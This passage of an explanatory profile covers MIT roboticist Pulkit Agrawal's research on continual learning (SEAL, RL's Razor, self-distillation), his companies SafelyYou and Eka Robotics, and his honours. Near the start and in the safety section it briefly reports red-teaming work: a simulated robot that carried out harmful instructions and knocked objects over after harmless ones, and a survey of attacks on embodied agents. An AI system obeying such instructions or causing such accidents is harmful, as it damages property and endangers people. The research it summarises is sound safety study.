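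The team also looked at safety, which they defined narrowly as not knocking objects off the table. The simulated robot carried out instructions that were bound to make things fall. It also knocked things off after harmless requests, including one to turn a blue object by 10 degrees and keep it in place. Screening out dangerous instructions would not prevent accidents that follow harmless ones. The paper gives examples of such accidents but not how often they happened.

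Research on attacks of this kind has since grown. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) surveys attacks on robots that use language and vision models, and defences against those attacks. It also covers the networks and software the robots run on.

### Teaching a model to rewrite its lessons

The lab's other line of work concerns what happens to language models after release, when most of them stop learning. They can use information from the current conversation, but their weights stay the same. Developers can fine-tune them on new material, but this often works poorly or damages existing skills.

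In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write its own training material. Their system, SEAL, has one training loop inside another. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of the passage's implications, and SEAL fine-tunes a copy of the model on it. In the outer loop, the copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and the model learns to write more self-edits like those that improved the answers. The team found two standard RL algorithms unstable for the outer loop, so they fine-tuned the model on its successful self-edits instead.

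They tested a 7-billion-weight model on passages from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset:

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's notes, before RL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's notes | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage barely helped, while training on SEAL's notes worked slightly better than training on notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. In a second experiment, a smaller model chose its own training settings for visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark. It succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before RL. The test used only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and the team had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings; it solved all eight with settings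 chosen by people.

SEAL is computationally demanding, since testing a single self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds. It also needs a set of questions for every passage. When the model learned one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined.

### Why some training causes less forgetting

Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Three months later, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much forgetting two common training methods cause. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to copy example answers. In the kind of RL they studied, the model writes its own answers and learns from whether they are right. Training a model on its own current output is called on-policy training.

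The team trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot model to pick up a can in simulation. They tried dozens of settings for both RL and SFT, and tested the trained models on unrelated tasks. The models trained with RL learned the new task and kept nearly all their old abilities, while those trained with SFT could do as well on the new task only by losing older skills, most sharply in maths.

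To explain the difference, the team used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y) / Q(y)),

where the sum runs over every possible answer y. It is zero when P and Q are identical. Suppose a model gives answer A 60% of the time, B 20% and C 20%, and both A and B are correct. RL that rewards only correctness can remove C and leave the balance between A and B alone, giving 75% and 25%. The KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old is then 0.22. If the examples used for SFT all happen to give B, the model moves to 100% B, and the divergence is 1.61. Both models are now always right, but the second has changed far more.

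This preference for the nearest solution is the "razor" of the title. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the correct policy closest to the starting one. This happens because RL can only reinforce answers that the model already gives.

They tested the link between KL divergence and forgetting on a small network that could recognise digits and items of clothing. They retrained it to tell odd digits from even ones, counting any even digit as a correct answer for an even image, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence between the old and new models on the digit task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with at most 58% for changes in the network's weights. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

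The best evidence that distance matters more than the choice of algorithm comes from another test on the small network. The team worked out which correct labels would change the network least and used them for SFT. The network then forgot even less than it did with RL. The team also traced RL's advantage to on-policy training rather than to learning from wrong answers, which another group had proposed as the cause. RL that used only correct answers did about as well as the full version, while a method that learned from wrong answers written by a different model behaved like SFT.

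The team still does not know why a large change on a new task disrupts old skills. They also did not test the largest models, so the pattern may not hold for those.

### Learning from examples without a reward

RL needs a reward, but often there are only examples to learn from. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) found a way to train on-policy from examples alone. They use the same model as both "teacher" and "student". The teacher receives a question and an expert's answer, while the student receives only the question. The student writes a response, and training moves its next-word probabilities towards the teacher's. Two other papers proposed the same algorithm at about the same time.

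This works only if the teacher is good and stays close to the original model. On a tool-use task, the model solved 42% of problems by itself and all of them when shown an expert answer. The perfect score is unsurprising given that help, but the team also read 50 of the model's explanations and found the reasoning valid in every one. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT.

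To test how well a model learned new facts, the team used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model had not seen. The model got every detail right in 89% of answers after self-distillation, compared with 80% after SFT. On questions that required using the facts indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid, the scores were 98% and 80%. When one model learned three skills in turn, it kept the earlier ones with self-distillation but lost them with SFT as soon as the next task began.

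Self-distillation also helped with a model trained to reason at length before answering. Fine-tuning the model on medical questions with only short answers reduced its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses. Self-distillation instead raised its accuracy to 43.7% and kept most of the responses' original length.

The method depends on how well a model learns from an example in its prompt. On chemistry questions, it did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-weight model, but beat it by four points with 7 billion weights and by seven with 14 billion. It needs about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and takes four times as long. The trained model sometimes copies phrases such as "Based on the text" when there is no text, and it still forgets some of what it knew before. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) has since proposed a theory of how self-distillation and SFT affect what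 a model retains.

### Public statements on safety

Agrawal's clearest public statement on AI safety is in MIT CSAIL's April 2024 article about the curiosity work. He expected there to be thousands of models, which companies and labs would update frequently, and said it was important to verify them before the public could use them. "Manual verification of models is simply not scalable," he said, and he presented the lab's method as a way to reduce the human effort. He advised anyone worried about how a new model would behave to consider using the method. He did not say who should verify models or whether the law should require it.

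He has also co-authored papers that make recommendations about safety. Hong and colleagues wrote that the human-feedback training then in use was not enough to make language models safe. They acknowledged that people could misuse their technique, but argued that finding weaknesses would help developers build defences. Karnik and colleagues urged robot developers to put safety first and to train robots to refuse harmful instructions.

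According to The Cinemaholic, an entertainment website, Agrawal appeared in Netflix's *Unknown: Killer Robots* (2023), a documentary about the dangers of military AI. Neither Netflix's description nor the short cast list from Common Sense Media names him. The Cinemaholic quotes him on robot learning, not weapons. He says that "the physical world is really messy" and asks whether AI systems could adapt as animals and people do.

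Both red-teaming papers acknowledge funding from the US Army Research Office, the Office of Naval Research and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), as well as from companies such as Hyundai and Amazon. The US Air Force also sponsored one of the curiosity paper's authors. This funding is not evidence of Agrawal's opinions on military AI.

The ten recent talks on his web page have titles about robotics and learning, such as "Making Robots as Intelligent as ChatGPT" (2023). No statement by him on catastrophic risk, AI regulation or a pause in development was found on that page, in these papers or in the MIT article.

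## What are his companies, honours and present post?

### Post at MIT

MIT promoted Agrawal to associate professor without tenure on 1 July 2024, five years after he joined as an assistant professor. In September 2026, his web page still listed him as an associate professor.

At MIT, tenure usually comes a few years after promotion to associate professor. Among Agrawal's colleagues, Dirk Englund received tenure two years after reaching that rank, Luqiao Liu after three and Tim Kraska after four. MIT EECS's *Department of EECS Announces 2026 Promotions* lists four new associate professors without tenure and three new full professors, but not Agrawal. The list has no category for associate professors who receive tenure, so his absence doesn't show whether he has it.

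According to MIT EECS, Agrawal has chaired the reinforcement learning area of the department's PhD admissions and helped to organise the MIT Robotics Seminar. His web page lists two postdocs, 12 graduate students, one research staff member, and four master's and undergraduate students in his lab.

### SafelyYou

Before Eka Robotics, Agrawal co-founded SafelyYou, which uses computer vision to detect falls in video from dementia care. A person with dementia often can't explain how a fall happened, and there may be no witness. Video can show whether the person tripped, slipped or missed a chair, so staff can change the room or the routine.

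According to Agrawal's MIT CSAIL biography, the company has reduced falls in people with dementia "by over 40%". The biography gives no source for this figure, and doesn't state the number of residents, the length of time or whether there was a comparison group. These details matter because the number of falls varies a lot by chance. If a care home averages ten falls a month and the falls are independent of each other, it will have six or fewer in about one month in eight without any change in care. A 40% drop in one home over one month would therefore mean little, but the same drop across many homes over a year would be strong evidence. A fair test would also need similar homes without the cameras, because a home that installs them after an unusually bad period may improve anyway.

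Agrawal now describes his role at SafelyYou in the past tense. He still works on medical problems at MIT, and in 2025 he co-authored a paper on using reinforcement learning to choose insulin doses after heart surgery. He also advises the companies Tutor Intelligence and Lab0.

### Eka Robotics

Agrawal founded Eka Robotics in 2025 with Tuomas Haarnoja, who had worked on RL at Google Brain and then, from 2019, on RL and robotics at Google DeepMind. The company is in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and its Built In Boston profile lists 23 employees.

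Eka makes a robot hand and a vision-force-action model, which chooses the robot's actions from camera images and force readings. The name adapts "vision-language-action model", replacing language with force. Dina (2026) explains in *Eka Robotics raises $150M to teach robots to grip by feel* that the force sensors are in the hand, so the robot can detect when its grip is slipping and correct it.

Agrawal calls the difficulty the "last millimeter problem". He told the technology news site TechCrunch that vision "tells you roughly where the object is", but that grabbing and searching happen through forces.

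Simple physics shows why a camera is not enough. Suppose two fingers hold an object from opposite sides. Friction has to support the object's weight, so each finger must press with a force of at least

N = m · g / (2μ),

where m is the object's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction coefficient. For a 1 kg object with μ = 0.5, that is 9.8 newtons. If the surface is slippery and μ is only 0.2, it is 24.5 newtons. The two objects may look the same, and the fingers hide the points of contact from the camera. Always squeezing hard would prevent slips but crush anything soft. A robot that measures force can start with a light grip and tighten it when necessary.

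Other researchers also consider touch important. *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026), a research survey on touch and force sensing, describes both as essential feedback that complements vision and a robot's sense of its own position.

Eka trains its model much as the lab trained its robots, by RL in a simulator with varied objects, surroundings and physical conditions. The simulator also reproduces the different forces a robot may meet when it grasps something. Eka says it can generate thousands of hours of experience in minutes. This is possible because many simulated robots can practise at once. For example, 12,000 robots running at normal speed would produce 2,000 hours of experience in ten minutes.

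### Funding and performance

On 20 October 2026, Eka announced that it had raised $150 million in a round led by the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and F-Prime. The deal valued the company at $1.45 billion, including the new money. Eka had previously raised about $11 million, according to PitchBook figures that the Chinese trade journalist Zhou Jiaqi (2026) cites in *又一具身独角兽诞生！融资10亿，a16z、三星都投了*. Eka plans to use the money to train its model on more tasks and supply more customers.

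The performance figures all come from Eka. It says its robots pick up about 1,500 objects an hour, compared with about 600 for a person, that more than 95% of grasps succeed, and that the objects can weigh up to 1 kg. If the 1,500 are attempts, a 5% failure rate would mean 75 missed grasps an hour. The system's value would then depend on whether the robot can recover from a miss alone or needs a person to step in.

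Agrawal told TechCrunch that the hand's hardware costs less than $1,000. Eka rates the hand for 5 million cycles and hopes to reach 20 million, the standard for industrial robot arms. If each pick uses one cycle, a hand working non-stop at 1,500 picks an hour would reach 5 million in about 139 days and 20 million in about 18 months. Over 5 million picks, the hardware would cost about 0.02 cents per pick, and stopping work to replace the hand might well cost more than the hardware itself.

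Eka says it is running pilots with several industrial customers. Zhou names none of them and reports no results, so readers can't yet use the pilots to check the company's figures.

Shah (2026), in *10 Emerging Robotics Infrastructure Themes*, describes demonstrations in which Eka's robots pick up a raspberry without damaging it and screw in a light bulb, and writes that people had thought tasks like screwing in a light bulb were impossible for robots. Shah works for Obvious Ventures, which has invested in Eka twice. The demonstrations are evidence that the robots can do delicate work, but they don't show how often the robots succeed.

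Eka also has competitors in touch sensing. Dina reports that the Zurich company Enact raised $30 million in the same week to give robots a sense of touch, and that in May the Chinese robot-hand maker Linkerbot was seeking a $6 billion valuation.

### Simulation or demonstrations?

Language models could learn from the text on the internet, but no comparable store of robot data exists. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, calls this a "100,000-year data gap". Much of the industry is trying to fill it with recordings of people doing tasks, while Eka relies on simulation.

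The main argument for simulation is scale. More recordings take more human work, as Park and colleagues objected, while a simulator can run unattended.

Supporters of simulation also question the quality of the recordings. Shah notes that when people operate a robot remotely, the connection causes delays, and the operator usually can't feel what the robot touches. People can instead use a handheld gripper that records their movements, but it has to be comfortable and produce clean data. Jim Fan of Nvidia finds such devices cumbersome and contrasts them with cars, which can collect data while people drive. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that robots need the right data to become dexterous, and Shah takes this to include touch and force. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and ordinary video doesn't record what they sense.

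Shah also acknowledges that simulators still struggle with liquids and soft objects such as clothing, and that the sim-to-real gap remains. Shah considers the raspberry demonstration promising evidence that Eka can overcome these limits. The demonstration is encouraging because a raspberry is soft, but handling one is still much simpler than folding a shirt.

The case for demonstrations is that they come from the real world. A recording of someone folding a shirt involves a real shirt, so nobody has to write equations for the cloth. Engineers also avoid most of the environment shaping that Park and colleagues described. At the Southwest Research Institute, a research organisation in Texas, engineers have taught robots dexterous skills by having them imitate people. Evans describes this work in *Exploring the Future of Dexterous Robotics with Vision-Language-Action Models* and presents the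 approach as a way to automate complex, varied tasks that once seemed too hard for conventional programming.

In this dispute, Eka's choice to measure force is separate from its choice to train in simulation, so one could turn out to be right and the other wrong. Vision-language-action models can use force-sensor readings along with camera images, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication. The lab trained the hand in *Visual Dexterity* in simulation without any force sensors.

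Robotics companies also disagree about how general a robot's model should be. The founders of Physical Intelligence have bet on a single model for all robots and tasks. Its chief executive, Karol Hausman, and his colleague Michael Equi argue that such a model will outperform any specialist system, according to *Physical Intelligence*, a summary of their talk by the venture capital firm Peak XV. Eka says that robotics companies have had to choose between generality and performance until now, and that its own model offers both. The figures it has given are for picking up light objects, so they provide evidence of performance but little evidence of generality.

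**The case for combining the two** is that each can make up for what the other lacks. Some of the best evidence comes from Agrawal's own lab, where ResiP, which adds RL corrections to an imitation policy, far outperformed imitation alone in simulated assembly. Agrawal has also co-authored several other papers that mix the methods:

- *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (2025) uses RL to improve policies that generate actions in much the same way as image generators produce pictures.
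- *DexHub and DART* (2025) lets people operate simulated robots through augmented reality, so they can record demonstrations without a physical robot.
- *Reconciling Reality through Simulation* (2024) trains robots in simulated copies of real places, made from scans.
- *Robot Learning with Super-Linear Scaling* (2025) describes a way of collecting data and training in simulation in which performance grows faster than the human effort put in.

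The last of these is directly relevant to the objection that demonstrations take too much human work. If the result holds for other tasks, people would still have to help, but each extra hour of their time would achieve more.

Others are working on similar combinations. In a16z's *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics*, Fei-Fei Li, who created ImageNet and runs the company World Labs, and Yunzhu Li of Columbia University discuss training that starts from the real world, moves into simulation and then returns to real robots. World Labs has bought SceniX, which Yunzhu Li co-founded. Because a16z co-led Eka's funding round, it has a financial interest in simulation.

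Another option is a world model, an AI system that learns to predict how its surroundings will change in response to actions. Shah suggests world models could serve as more realistic simulators and narrow the sim-to-real gap. Waymo already uses them to train driverless cars for rare events, such as meeting an elephant. A world model that learned from recordings would turn real data into simulated practice, so the choice between real data and simulation would be less strict.

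The lab's results favour a combination, but the comparison covers only simulated assembly. A better test would give each method the same real robot, the same tasks and the same number of hours of human work, including time spent building simulators, designing rewards and recording demonstrations.

### Honours

Agrawal's honours since he joined MIT have mostly been for robotics. His lab won the Best Paper Award at the 2021 Conference on Robot Learning for its work on in-hand reorientation.

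In 2024, he received an early-career academic award in robotics and automation from the IEEE, a professional association for engineers. He has also received the Young Alumnus Award from IIT Kanpur.

He then received the 2025 Toshio Fukuda Young Professional Award from IROS, a major international robotics conference. The award recognized his contributions to robot learning, policy learning, agile locomotion and dexterous manipulation, according to New India Abroad's *Faez Ahmed and Pulkit Agrawal receive MIT research honors*. His MIT colleague YuFeng Chen, who builds insect-sized flying robots, also received it that year. The two had worked together on using RL to make such robots hover.

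Agrawal has also received research awards from Sony, Salesforce and Amazon. Two of the lab's other projects won workshop prizes in 2025. DEXOP, the hand exoskeleton, won one at a robotics conference, and *RL's Razor*, the study of forgetting, won one at the machine learning conference NeurIPS.
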